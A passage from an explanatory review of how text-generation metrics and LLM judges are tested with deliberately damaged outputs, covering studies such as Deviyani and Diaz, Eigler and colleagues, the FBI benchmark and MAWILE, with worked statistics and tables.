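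Some of this is arithmetic, since an average of more numbers varies less. If all nine perturbations applied to every output, averaging four of them would reduce the variance to 5/32, or 16%, of its value for single perturbations, even if most of the nine were badly chosen. Mixing makes a result depend less on which perturbations are drawn, but ROUGE-1's zero on swaps still lowers its average, and a list of mostly deletions would still favour the length metric. Deviyani and Diaz give the results for each perturbation in an appendix, and these are more useful for finding what a metric misses.

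The mixture of perturbations can also differ between contexts. A rule that replaces names can't be applied to a sentence without names, so if a system translated many such sentences, its outputs receive more of the other perturbations. Part of the difference in accuracy between two contexts may therefore come from the perturbations rather than the outputs.

### Every metric's accuracy changed with context

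Deviyani and Diaz expected the accuracy of each metric to differ between contexts, and they used a chi-squared test to check this. The test starts from the number of correct and incorrect pairs in each context and compares them with the numbers that equal accuracy everywhere would produce. If O is an observed number and E the corresponding expected one, the statistic is

χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E.

The result was significant for every metric in all three tasks, but with so much data even a small difference is significant. The translation data contain roughly 10,000 pairs per system. If a metric had an accuracy of 90% in one context and 89% in another, with 10,000 pairs in each, equal accuracy would give 8,950 correct and 1,050 incorrect pairs in both. χ² would then be 2 × 50²/8,950 + 2 × 50²/1,050, or 5.3, which is above 3.84, the usual threshold for two contexts.

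The published χ² statistics limit how much a metric's accuracy could have varied across systems. Its standard deviation is at most √(χ²/4n), where n is the total number of pairs. The last column below uses n = 600,000, or four pairs for each of the 150,000 translations. The limits would be higher if fewer pairs entered the test.

| Metric | χ² across 62 systems | Upper limit on standard deviation (percentage points) |
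|---|---|---|
| COMET | 703 | 1.7 |
| ROUGE-1 | 1,918 | 2.8 |
| BLEU | 3,529 | 3.8 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 5,485 | 4.8 |
| BLEURT | 19,875 | 9.1 |

The change in COMET's accuracy was therefore statistically significant but probably small, while BLEURT's accuracy may have changed a great deal. Language is a possible cause, because Deviyani and Diaz ran metrics with default settings and their software library's default BLEURT model was trained for English, whereas two of the three language pairs have German or Russian output. A system that translated only into Russian would then look like a difficult context for BLEURT, however good its translations were.

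The chi-squared test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but the four pairs made from one translation are not, and neither are pairs from different systems that translated the same sentence. This makes the exact significance levels unreliable, although the larger differences would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

For speech recognition, the contexts were 73 speakers, and some of the variation in metric accuracy between them comes from how the metrics count errors. Word error rate is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the transcript into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. If a transcript is already perfect, any change to its words raises the error rate, so the metric passes automatically. If a phonetic substitution falls on a word that was already wrong, the error rate usually stays the same, and the tie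 counts as a failure. If a quarter of a speaker's words are wrong, about a quarter of these substitutions end in a tie. The metric's accuracy is therefore bound to be lower for speakers whom the systems transcribe badly.

In the speech results, the chi-squared values for word information lost and word information preserved, 1,328 and 3,956, look odd. Word information lost is defined as 1 minus word information preserved, so the two metrics should have exactly the same accuracy for every speaker. The code may have treated ties or rounding differently for the two metrics. In the ranking results, precision and recall at the same cut-off do have identical results, as they should, because they always order two lists for one user the same way.

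### The order of the metrics changed in two of the three tasks

A developer choosing between metrics needs to know whether the best metric in one context is also the best in another. Deviyani and Diaz ranked the metrics by accuracy in each context and compared the rankings using a correlation coefficient that gives more weight to the top ranks. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson introduced this coefficient in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (2008) because the more common Kendall's tau penalizes swapping the two best items no more than swapping the two worst.

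Take a ranking of N items that we want to compare with a correct one. For the item in position i, let C(i) be the number of items above it that the correct ranking also places above it. The correlation is

τ_AP = (2/(N − 1)) Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1,

where i runs from 2 to N. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Mistakes near the top cost more because there are few items above to compare with. Yilmaz and colleagues give an example with eight items whose correct order is 1 to 8. Kendall's tau is 0.64 for both of the rankings below, but τ_AP separates them clearly.

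| Ranking | Kendall's tau | τ_AP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

In translation, the correlation between two systems' metric rankings varied considerably from pair to pair. The global ranking of the metrics was also a poor guide to their ranking for individual systems. But trained and embedding-based metrics generally ranked above those that count overlap, and the order changed mostly among similar metrics. Context therefore seems to matter less when choosing between COMET and BLEU than when choosing between two trained metrics. Deviyani and Diaz suggest using a metric that needs less compute when it is nearly as accurate as one that needs more.

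The order changed for ranking metrics too, but groups of algorithms had similar results. A developer might therefore be able to choose a metric for a new algorithm from the results for similar algorithms, without running a new test.

In speech recognition, the order of the metrics hardly changed. Deviyani and Diaz point out that a recording usually has one correct transcript, while a sentence has many good translations. The five speech metrics also count much the same errors in slightly different ways, so their order was less likely to change.

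The study does not test whether changes in the order of metrics are statistically significant. Two metrics with nearly equal accuracy can swap places by chance, which may explain some of the crossings in translation. The weighting increases the effect of chance swaps at the top of the list.

### Low accuracy on poor translations

Deviyani and Diaz also grouped the translations by quality, using existing human ratings. In all three language pairs, accuracy was low for poor translations and rose almost linearly as quality improved. They conclude that metrics have trouble distinguishing between very low levels of quality. But poor outputs are also hard to make worse, as they acknowledge, and this affects the test.

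A poor translation often contains words that don't belong. In "The minister has the resigned yesterday", removing a random word has a one-in-six chance of deleting the second "the", which improves the sentence. Replacing a wrong pronoun at random may produce the right one, and removing a negation helps if the system had added it by mistake. When the change improves the translation, the pair has the wrong label, and a perfect metric would be marked wrong on it.

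The random ranker, a baseline in the ranking task that puts films in arbitrary order, is an extreme case. Swapping films in a random list produces another random list, which is as likely to be better as worse, so no metric can be expected to score above 50%. Deviyani and Diaz found that all metrics had more trouble with this ranker's lists, but this is not evidence about the metrics' quality, because the method assumes outputs that are better than random.

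Many swaps in a poor list also change nothing. Valcarce and colleagues explain that most ranking metrics treat films the user hasn't rated as not liked. If only two of 100 films count as liked, a single random swap exchanges a liked film with one that isn't in just 4% of cases. With 20 liked films, the figure is 32%. If the metric only distinguishes liked films from the rest, the other swaps leave the scores unchanged and count as failures. Swapping several items reduces this problem but does not remove it.

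Deviyani and Diaz don't estimate how much label errors lower the measured accuracy. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, gives an idea. Suppose a metric picks the truly better text with probability a, and a share e of the pairs have the wrong label, independently of the metric's mistakes. The metric then agrees with the label in two cases: when both are right and when both are wrong. Its observed accuracy is

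a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With a = 0.90 and e = 0.2, this is 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74.

| Share of wrong labels | Observed accuracy if true accuracy is 0.90 | Observed accuracy if true accuracy is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

If poor translations have more label errors, a metric that is equally good everywhere would thus seem less accurate on them. When two metrics are compared, the better one also loses more measured accuracy, so they look more alike than they are. But their order stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Under these assumptions, label errors could explain why accuracy changes with context, but not why the order of the metrics changes.

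The formula can also be inverted to estimate the true accuracy. If someone estimates e by checking a sample of pairs by hand, the true accuracy is (o − e)/(1 − 2e), where o is the observed accuracy. For o = 0.74, this gives 0.90 if e is 0.2 but 0.80 if e is 0.1, so the sample must be large enough to estimate e precisely. A separate sample for each level of quality would show how much of the trend comes from bad labels. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because wrong labels are probably most common where the two texts are nearly equal in quality, and metrics make most of their mistakes there too.

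Some of the trend comes from a real weakness of the metrics. As with the truncated summaries, removing a word that has no match in the reference raises unigram F1. If no word is repeated, the accuracy of unigram F1 on removals is therefore the share of the output's words that match, which is 90% when nine of ten match and 30% when three do. This alone makes accuracy rise in a straight line from poor to good translations, at least where quality and overlap rise together. Many of the unmatched words are correct synonyms whose removal does harm the text, as labelled, so the metric is wrong to score the damaged version higher.

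Human ratings also show that metrics can be less accurate on poor translations. Fomicheva and Specia (2019), in *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes*, divided 3,360 machine translations into a better and a worse half. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.46 in the better half and 0.16 in the worse half. One reason is that poor translations share few words with the reference, which leaves BLEU little information for telling bad from very bad. The gap was much smaller for chrF, at 0.43 and 0.32, and almost vanished when they left out translations identical to the reference. Poor translations are also harder for people to rate. Ratings of the same translation had a standard deviation of 28 points out of 100 when the average rating was below 50, and 21 points when it was above.

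High accuracy on good translations should be interpreted with the same care. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings for different translations of the same sentence. On English–German data from 2023, COMET's correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for all translations but 0.20 for those without a major error. Some drop is natural because translations without major errors have similar ratings and often tie. But the result shows that a metric can detect damage to a good translation and still be bad at choosing between two good ones, which developers of strong systems need it to do.

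### BLEU early and COMET later

Deviyani and Diaz conclude that evaluators should define the context, measure local accuracy, choose a metric that is stable in that context, and repeat the measurement as the system improves. Their example is a team building a translation system for a language with little training data. The team finds that BLEU distinguishes more reliably between poor translations and COMET between good ones, so it uses BLEU in early development and switches to COMET later.

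This scenario is imagined, not a result of the study. The study's own experiments give little support to the scenario's first half, since trained metrics generally did better than overlap counts. Fomicheva and Specia offer a better candidate for early development. In the worse half of their data, chrF (0.32) and Meteor (0.31), which also matches word stems and synonyms, had about twice BLEU's correlation with human ratings. COMET did not exist yet, so they could not compare it with BLEU.

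*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, adds support for avoiding BLEU once translations are good. BLEU scores were below 0.20 for translations that experts had rated as nearly perfect but whose wording differed from the reference. COMET understated how bad the worst translations were. Human scores for two badly failed passages were 56.7 points lower than for the rest, but COMET's score was only 4.8% lower. COMET still ranked the failed passages below the others on average, so it would have passed a test of order, but someone who looked only at its score might not have noticed that anything was seriously wrong.

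### Easy, unrealistic and equally weighted errors

Damage to a very good output can be too easy to detect. Deviyani and Diaz say that their perturbations degrade good outputs catastrophically, which most metrics will detect. High local accuracy for a strong system may therefore reflect an easy test. Such a system would also rarely leave out a word, so deleting one is an unrealistic error. They call for perturbations that reliably make a text worse and also resemble errors likely to occur in the context. These two aims conflict, because a subtle change, such as the paper's own substitution of "enjoy" for "like", is more likely not to be an error. Human annotators could supply realistic pairs instead, but they would cost much more.

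Local accuracy also weights all pairs made from the same input equally, although some outputs and errors are much more common than others. Suppose a metric correctly judges 99% of pairs with a missing word and 60% of pairs with a wrong name. With equal weights, its accuracy is about 80%. If the system gets nine names wrong for every word it leaves out, the metric's accuracy on the system's actual errors is 64%. Deviyani and Diaz would like to weight the pairs by how often they occur, but they regard estimating those frequencies as a hard research problem.

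## Graded damage written by language models, checked against human ratings

Testers use damaged text as a substitute for human ratings, so metrics that do well on one should do well on the other. Testers can check this by ranking a set of metrics by agreement with people, ranking them again by results on damaged text, and comparing the two rankings. Eigler and colleagues did this for translation, summarisation and question answering. Like Deviyani and Diaz, they used language models to damage text, but they used them for all of the damage and at six set levels.

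### Six levels of damage

The model receives a reference and a damage level from 0 to 5 and rewrites the reference to match that level. The instructions depend on the task.

| Level | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct paraphrase | Correct paraphrase |
| 1 | Error in spelling, punctuation or agreement | True but less precise |
| 2 | A detail is missing | A name, date or place is missing |
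| 3 | One word has the wrong meaning | One name, date or place is wrong but plausible |
| 4 | The whole sentence has a different meaning, for example through negation | The main subject or object is wrong |
| 5 | Fluent sentence unrelated to the source | Fluent answer that is completely wrong |

For summaries, the level sets the share of the reference's facts that the new text should keep, from 100% at level 0 to 0% at level 5. This imitates the human ratings in RoSE, the summarisation dataset, whose annotators checked which facts from a reference each summary contained.

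Each metric then scores the rewritten texts against the original references. If s is the list of scores and l the list of levels, the metric's result is

r_syn = ρ(s, −l),

where ρ is again Spearman's rank correlation. The minus sign is there because a higher level means a worse text. The metric's correlation with human ratings, r_hum = ρ(s, h), comes from the outputs of real systems.

Level 0 adds an invariance test to an otherwise directional test. A metric that counts shared words can penalise a correct paraphrase more than a serious error, such as the inserted "not" in the weather forecast.

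BLEU had this problem with Czech questions. When it compared runs of up to four words, its scores had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings. Their correlation with the damage levels was −0.30 when Meta's Llama 3.3 did the rewriting without worked examples, so BLEU tended to give more heavily damaged answers higher scores.

### Meta-correlation

Eigler and colleagues call the correlation between the two sets of metric results the meta-correlation:

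MC = ρ(r_hum, r_syn),

where r_hum and r_syn now stand for the lists of results for all the metrics. The table shows four invented metrics.

| Metric | r_hum | Rank | r_syn | Rank | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 0.60 | 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 3 | 0.20 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.30 | 4 | −0.10 | 4 | 0 |

For k metrics without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(k(k² − 1)). Here it is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. Metric D agrees moderately with people and slightly prefers damaged text, but this doesn't lower the meta-correlation because D comes last in both rankings. A high meta-correlation means that damaged text and human ratings rank the metrics in a similar order, but r_syn can still be a poor estimate of how well a metric agrees with people.

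With few metrics, a high meta-correlation can arise by chance. Four metrics can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those orders give a meta-correlation of 0.80 or more, so a random ranking would reach 0.80 one time in six.

### Large differences between tasks

Eigler and colleagues used three models to write the damaged outputs: Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 30B. They ran each model with and without examples in the prompt. The table gives the lowest and highest of the six meta-correlations for each dataset.

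| Task | Data | Meta-correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Czech | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Question answering | Slovak | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| Question answering | Ukrainian | 0.61 to 0.82 |
| Question answering | English (MOCHA) | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| Summarisation | English (RoSE) | 0.04 to 0.83 |
| Translation | Czech–Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Translation | English–Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Translation | English–Icelandic | 0.27 to 0.51 |

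The high meta-correlations for Czech–Ukrainian translation are partly an artefact of the standard ROUGE software, which discards most Cyrillic characters and so has almost nothing to compare in a Ukrainian text. All four versions of ROUGE in the study had correlations of about zero with human ratings and also came last on damaged text. Having the same four metrics at the bottom of both rankings raises the meta-correlation, regardless of how the other metrics rank.

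Recalculating the figures without ROUGE, using the published results for each metric, lowers the range from 0.79–0.95 to 0.67–0.91. This is still well above the English–Czech figures, so the artefact explains only part of the difference.

Eigler and colleagues point out that English–Czech systems, by contrast, have long done well, which makes their outputs hard to rank. Of the 28 metric settings in the study, 22 had a correlation with human ratings between 0.20 and 0.26, so their order is largely due to chance. But with damage written by Llama 3.3, the same five settings, four COMET models and one BLEURT model, led both the human-based and damage-based rankings. A developer looking for a good metric would therefore have found the right group, though the meta-correlation was only 0.41 with examples and 0.49 without.

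The summarisation results depended heavily on which model wrote the damaged summaries. With examples in the prompt, Qwen's summaries gave a meta-correlation of 0.83 and Llama 3.3's gave 0.04. One possible reason for the low figure is that the prompt required each damaged summary to stay within 10% of the reference's length, which makes word-overlap precision and recall almost equal.

Real summaries vary more in length than Llama 3.3's damaged ones, and RoSE's human scores reward recall. The METEOR setting that favours recall had a correlation of 0.71 with those scores, against 0.40 for the corresponding setting that favours precision. On Llama 3.3's summaries both settings had a correlation of 0.30, so testing on the damaged texts alone would have missed this difference in agreement with human scores.

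### Seven metrics counted as 28

The study tests seven metrics (BLEU, ROUGE, chrF, METEOR, BERTScore, COMET and BLEURT) in four settings each, such as BLEU with different maximum n-gram lengths. This gives 28 data points for the correlation, but they are not independent, because a test with damaged text that is fair to one version of chrF is probably fair to the other three.

This makes the significance tests too lenient. To be significant at the 5% level, a Spearman correlation has to be about 0.37 with 28 independent points, but about 0.79 with seven. The appropriate threshold is probably in between, since some settings differ a great deal. For example, one of the four COMET models, COMET-QE, doesn't use a reference. Most translation results other than Czech–Ukrainian would be significant under the first threshold but not the second.

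The best results drop less. For Czech questions damaged by Qwen without examples, recalculating with one common setting of each metric gives 0.86 instead of 0.96. Other settings would give somewhat different values.

### Whether the text matches its level

Each text is labelled with the level the model was asked for, so any text that is better or worse than requested has a wrong label. Eigler and colleagues check the levels only indirectly, through the meta-correlation. They also tried five wordings of the instructions for Czech questions, and the meta-correlation had a standard deviation of less than 0.06 across them. This suggests that the exact wording matters little, at least on the dataset where the method works best.

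Some of the prompts' examples don't fit the definitions. A level 3 summary should keep 40% of the facts. In the example, the reference reports that Chelsea didn't get a penalty when Arsenal's goalkeeper hit Oscar inside the box. The damaged version changes the teams, both players and the location, so none of the original facts survives, which makes it level 5 by the prompt's definition.

Short answers have too little content for six levels of damage. One level 3 example changes the capital of Slovakia from Bratislava to Košice. A level 5 example changes the Czech capital from Prague to Ostrava, "known for its beaches". Both answers name the wrong city, and a human rater might well give both the lowest score. A metric that does the same will correlate less with the levels, even though its scores are correct.

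For translation, the order of the levels is debatable. A spelling mistake is level 1 and a missing adjective is level 2, but many readers would hardly notice that the adjective was missing. Such problems affect all metrics, but not equally. For instance, if people consider a spelling mistake worse than a small omission, metrics that are sensitive to spelling are marked down more than others.

### Harmful edits compared with harmless ones

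A simpler design uses two groups of edits instead of six levels. Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021), in *Pushing the Right Buttons*, used it to rank reference-free metrics for translation into English. Six kinds of edit should preserve the meaning, such as removing punctuation, replacing articles or changing capitals. Eight should alter it, such as removing a negation, deleting a content word, inserting a random word or replacing the translation with the source text.

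The researchers tested five metrics, three of which are versions of TransQuest, which adapts a large multilingual language model to predict human ratings. SentSim measures similarity between source and translation without training on ratings, and OpenKiwi is an older and lighter trained model. For each metric, they subtracted the average score after harmful edits from the average score after harmless ones, a difference that should be large for a good metric.

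The table compares the gap, calculated from the published average scores, with the metric's Pearson correlation with human ratings.

| Metric | Russian: gap | Russian: human | Estonian: gap | Estonian: human | Nepali: gap | Nepali: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoTransQuest | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| MultiTransQuest | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| SiameseTransQuest | −0.01 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
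| SentSim | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| OpenKiwi | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

Kanojia and colleagues conclude that the gap predicts a metric's overall performance. The study also covers Romanian and Sinhala, but for four of the five metrics, the published correlations with human ratings are the same in both languages, which may be a copying error.

In the three languages above, the gap clearly identifies the two best metrics but is little help in ranking the rest. For Russian, SiameseTransQuest's scores match human ratings far better than SentSim's do, yet neither metric has a positive gap. Part of the problem may be the scale, since SiameseTransQuest's average scores for Estonian were 0.92 before the edits and 0.91 after either kind of edit, which leaves little room for a gap.

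One kind of edit can also distort the ranking, because a metric may handle it well through a technical detail that has little to do with judging ordinary translations. OpenKiwi did better than expected on Sinhala and Nepali, which Kanojia and colleagues attribute to copied source text. OpenKiwi uses a separate vocabulary for each language, so it treats the words in a copied source as unknown and gives the copy a low score. MonoTransQuest, whose language model represents many languages together, failed to penalise copies properly.

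The division into edits that alter the meaning and edits that don't is not always convincing. Repeating a word counts as altering the meaning, although "after realizing realizing it" means the same as "after realizing it". A metric with a good overall gap between the two groups can still fail badly on some kinds of error. MonoTransQuest's scores fell about as little for removed negations and for antonyms as for harmless edits. In one example, it gave 0.83 to a translation in which Blackwood "had not intended to offend Buddhism" and 0.82 to one in which he "had intended" to.

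### Benchmarks that language models build and grade

Both designs above test metrics that give a continuous score, but LLM judges often give a rating from 1 to 5. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces two kinds of benchmark to test such judges, one for ratings and one for fine distinctions. The benchmarks start from two datasets with human ratings, SummEval for news summaries and Topical-Chat for dialogue responses.

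In both kinds, GPT-4o writes a good text and OpenAI's o1 model inserts errors that each harm one aspect of quality, such as the logical order of a summary. For the fine distinctions, o1 adds one error at a time and keeps the earlier ones. This produces a sequence of 16 summaries for each of 100 articles and each of four aspects, or 6,400 texts. The judge scores every text separately, and its accuracy is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the text with fewer errors gets the higher score.

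For the ratings benchmark, o1 inserts several errors into a text at once, and GPT-4o mini compares the result with anchor texts that already have ratings. Hu and colleagues selected five anchors from the original dataset for each rating and quality, choosing the texts on which the human annotators and GPT-4o agreed most closely. A text with a rating of 3 should usually beat the anchors rated 2, lose to those rated 4, and win about as often as it loses against those rated 3. Each new text receives the rating that best fits its wins and losses.

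Agreement between the judge's ratings and these labels is measured by a weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ|i − j|n(i, j) / Σ|i − j|e(i, j),

where n(i, j) is the number of texts that the judge rates i and the benchmark rates j, and e(i, j) is the number expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. An error of two points costs twice as much as an error of one. In the published version, Hu and colleagues replaced kappa with a measure that doesn't assume equal steps between ratings.

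The two benchmarks produced different rankings of the 16 judges, all models from 2023 and 2024. Qwen-2.5-72B was best at ratings, with a kappa of 0.79, but fifth at fine distinctions. Themis-8B, a model trained for evaluation, was third at ratings but last at fine distinctions, with 42%. It may often have given neighbouring texts the same score, which counts as a failure. DeepSeek-V3 was the best at fine distinctions but reached only 70%.

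Two people checked 200 of the summaries, half by rating them and half by comparing neighbouring texts. They agreed with the benchmark's labels in 84.5% of cases. If the labels were wrong in the other 15.5%, the correction formula from the previous section would raise GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on summaries, which was the highest, from 67% to about 75%. This is a rough estimate, because people also make mistakes and the 84.5% combines two different tasks.

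Hu and colleagues also tested seven of the judges on the original SummEval ratings, keeping only summaries on which all three annotators agreed. This allows a comparison like the one Eigler and colleagues made, although Hu and colleagues didn't calculate a meta-correlation.

| Judge | Kappa, human ratings | Kappa, new benchmark | Accuracy, human ratings | Accuracy, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
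| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.342 | 0.617 | 0.839 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.301 | 0.646 | 0.815 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.225 | 0.653 | 0.835 | 0.669 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.217 | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.657 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.211 | 0.642 | 0.842 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.128 | 0.650 | 0.815 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.114 | 0.596 | 0.807 | 0.602 |

The meta-correlation is about 0.7 for accuracy but 0.14 for kappa. GPT-4 Turbo drops from first to sixth, and Qwen rises from fourth to first. Seven judges are too few for a firm conclusion, and four of them score almost the same on the new benchmark. The human data are also unbalanced. For factual consistency, 1,306 of the 1,340 remaining summaries had the top rating, so a judge that is slightly too strict does badly. Still, these figures don't support using the artificial ratings to choose a judge for real summaries.

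### When the generator and the metric share a model

A test becomes circular when the same model damages the texts and judges them. If the model wrongly treats a change as serious, it will make that change at a high damage level and later give the text a low score, so the score matches the label only because both come from the same mistake. The model can also miss the loss of an important detail in a rewrite, label the text a harmless paraphrase and then score it highly.

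Eigler and colleagues consider this circularity critical mainly when an LLM judge is the same model that damaged the text. None of their seven metrics is an LLM judge, so their results avoid the clearest form of the problem. A weaker form is still possible because BLEURT's early training used artificially damaged sentences, which may give it the same advantage as MetricX-24's synthetic training data.

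Hu and colleagues' benchmarks are more exposed to circularity. GPT-4o writes the original texts and helps to choose the anchors, GPT-4o mini assigns the ratings, and both are among the judges. In the table above, GPT-4o mini rises from sixth place on human ratings to third on the ratings that it helped to assign. Circularity would produce such a rise, but Qwen also rose three places and had no part in building the benchmark. GPT-4o mini came sixth among all 16 judges, so any advantage it had did not put it at the top.

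Metrics can also influence the generator directly. *LLM-Based Synthetic Data Generation for NLP Metric Validation* (2026), a thesis from Charles University, extends the method of Eigler and colleagues to eight languages. To reduce costs, it trains a small, one-billion-parameter model to damage the texts, with a combination of metrics guiding the training. The small model achieves most of the large models' performance. But if a tester used its texts to rank the same metrics, those metrics would have an advantage because they had helped define what counts as damage. Leaving each metric out of the training before testing it would remove this advantage.

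### Human ratings for the check itself

Meta-correlation requires human ratings, which the method is supposed to replace. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, describe the same difficulty with LLM judges. The judges' ratings often agree closely with people's but sometimes don't, and it takes human ratings to tell which is the case. A developer with enough ratings to check the damaged texts could use them to choose a metric directly.

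Damaged text saves money only if results from it carry over to tasks or languages without human ratings. If they do, cost is a strong argument for using it. Hu and colleagues spent about $326 building both summary benchmarks, including 1.3 million comparisons by GPT-4o mini.

Human ratings are also an imperfect standard for checking the damage. Hu and colleagues asked two people to re-compare pairs of summaries from SummEval. When all three original annotators had rated one summary exactly one point higher, the new judgements matched that order 88% of the time. When only one of the three had rated the summaries differently, agreement fell to 42%. Small differences in average ratings may therefore not reflect differences in quality, and a low meta-correlation can come from noise in the human ranking as well as from flawed damage.

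Eigler and colleagues accept that a new task or language may need a small pilot set of human ratings. But a pilot on one dataset is a weak guide to another. Qwen was the best of the three models for English reading questions but the worst for translation from English into Hausa, where its meta-correlations were 0.03 and −0.02 by Kendall's tau.

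## Planted errors as tests of LLM judges

LLM judges often have to score answers that have no reference, such as a chat assistant's advice on managing time. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues adapted the 2021 templates for such judges.

The FBI benchmark contains 2,400 changed answers. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, wrote the original answers to about 500 prompts and then damaged them in 22 ways. The errors concern long-form writing (misspellings, events out of order), facts (1887 for 1987), instructions (doing less than the user requested) and reasoning (2πr as the area of a circle). Seventeen graduate students compared the changed answers with the originals and counted a change as an error only if they thought it should lower the score. They put harmless changes in a separate group of 516 answers,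 which also includes paraphrases by another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other 1,884 answers contain errors.

### How FBI counts a miss

Doddapaneni and colleagues tested five judges in three set-ups, each with its own definition of a miss. In plain scoring, the judge scores the original and the damaged answer separately, and it misses the error if the damaged answer's score is no lower. In pairwise choice, the judge is given both answers and may call them equally good. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and it misses the error unless it chooses the original both times. In scoring with a reference, the judge is given the original as the reference answer and scores only the damaged one, and it misses the error if it gives a perfect score.

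The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's misses when it also had to explain its verdict.

| Set-up | Long-form | Factual | Instructions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scoring | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% |
| Pairwise choice | 77% | 46% | 67% | 35% |
| With a reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% |

GPT-4-Turbo missed fewer errors with a reference, but the two definitions of a missed error are not equally strict. With a reference, an error counts as missed only if the damaged answer gets ten points out of ten. A judge that gave every answer nine would therefore miss no errors with a reference, but it would miss all of them in plain scoring, because the original and damaged answers would score the same. GPT-4-Turbo missed the errors in 80 of the 100 misspelled answers in plain scoring and in only 14 with a reference, but with the reference it gave nine points to another 72.

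The pairwise definition is strict in a different way, because a judge that picked at random would choose the original in both orders only a quarter of the time and so miss 75% of the errors. GPT-4-Turbo missed 77% of the long-form errors, but it wasn't guessing, because it never chose the damaged version in both orders. Its misses were ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

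Sometimes the judge's explanation mentioned the error but the score did not drop. Doddapaneni and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to search the judge's explanations for errors that had left the score unchanged. In plain scoring, the explanations mentioned 47 of the 124 unpenalized reasoning errors, but only 36 of the 303 unpenalized long-form errors.

### Full marks for harmless changes

Llama-3-70B seemed by far the best judge when given a reference. The table shows how often four judges gave full marks when they had a reference. Prometheus 2 was trained specifically for evaluation.

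| Judge | Long-form errors | Factual errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 26% | 11% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 7% | 33% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3% | 1% | 13% |
| Prometheus 2 | 51% | 62% | 38% |

A good judge would score low in the first two columns and high in the third. Llama-3-70B missed almost no errors, but it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmlessly changed answers. It rarely gave a perfect score to anything, so its low miss rate is weak evidence that it recognises errors. GPT-4-Turbo missed more errors but was much better at distinguishing damaged answers from harmlessly changed ones. Prometheus 2 gave full marks to factual errors more often than to harmless changes. The harmless changes form one pooled set, so comparing them with a single type of task is only approximate.

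Directional tests alone would make Llama-3-70B look better than it is, as with unigram F1 in the weather forecast. Invariance tests alone can also mislead, because a judge that gives every output eight points passes them all.

GPT-4-Turbo's results in plain scoring show a similar trade-off. When Doddapaneni and colleagues added a detailed rubric, the share of long-form errors it missed rose from 57% to 85%, but the share of harmless changes that did not affect its score also rose, from 71% to 96%. The rubric's three-point scale probably explains part of both changes, because a coarse scale can hide small differences. GPT-4-Turbo missed slightly fewer errors when they widened the scale to five points.

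Human vetting may not have removed all label errors. In 81 answers, the planted error was a wrong assumption about the instruction. When GPT-4-Turbo compared these with the originals, it preferred the damaged version in 43 cases and the original in four. It may have wrongly rewarded the extra material, or some of the assumptions may have improved the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had more detailed instructions, preferred the original in 25 cases and the damaged version in 20, so these pairs may be close calls. Someone would have to reread the pairs to find out.

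### Auditing a judge without gold labels

The judges in FBI are now more than two years old. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for auditing any judge and applies it to more recent ones. An audit needs only a working judge and some typical items for it to evaluate, without gold labels (verdicts already established as correct).

Hassell and colleagues describe a judge's verdict as

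z = κ(M(P, R, x, y)),

where M is the language model, P the prompt that tells it how to judge, R the rubric, x the input to the system under evaluation, y that system's output, and κ the code that turns the model's reply into a verdict. MAWILE can change P, R, x and y, whereas FBI changes only y. Changing x can make an untouched answer worse, for example by adding a requirement that the answer does not meet.

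The audit first runs the judge repeatedly on the unmodified items. The most common verdict, or the average score, becomes the baseline, and the disagreement between runs shows how much the judge varies on identical input. A planning model then proposes perturbations from a catalogue of 16 invariant and seven directional types, which the user can edit. Each type specifies what it changes, when it applies, and whether and how the verdict should change. For a rubric that rewards depth, for instance, the planner left out a test that changes an answer's length, because length may legitimately affect the score.

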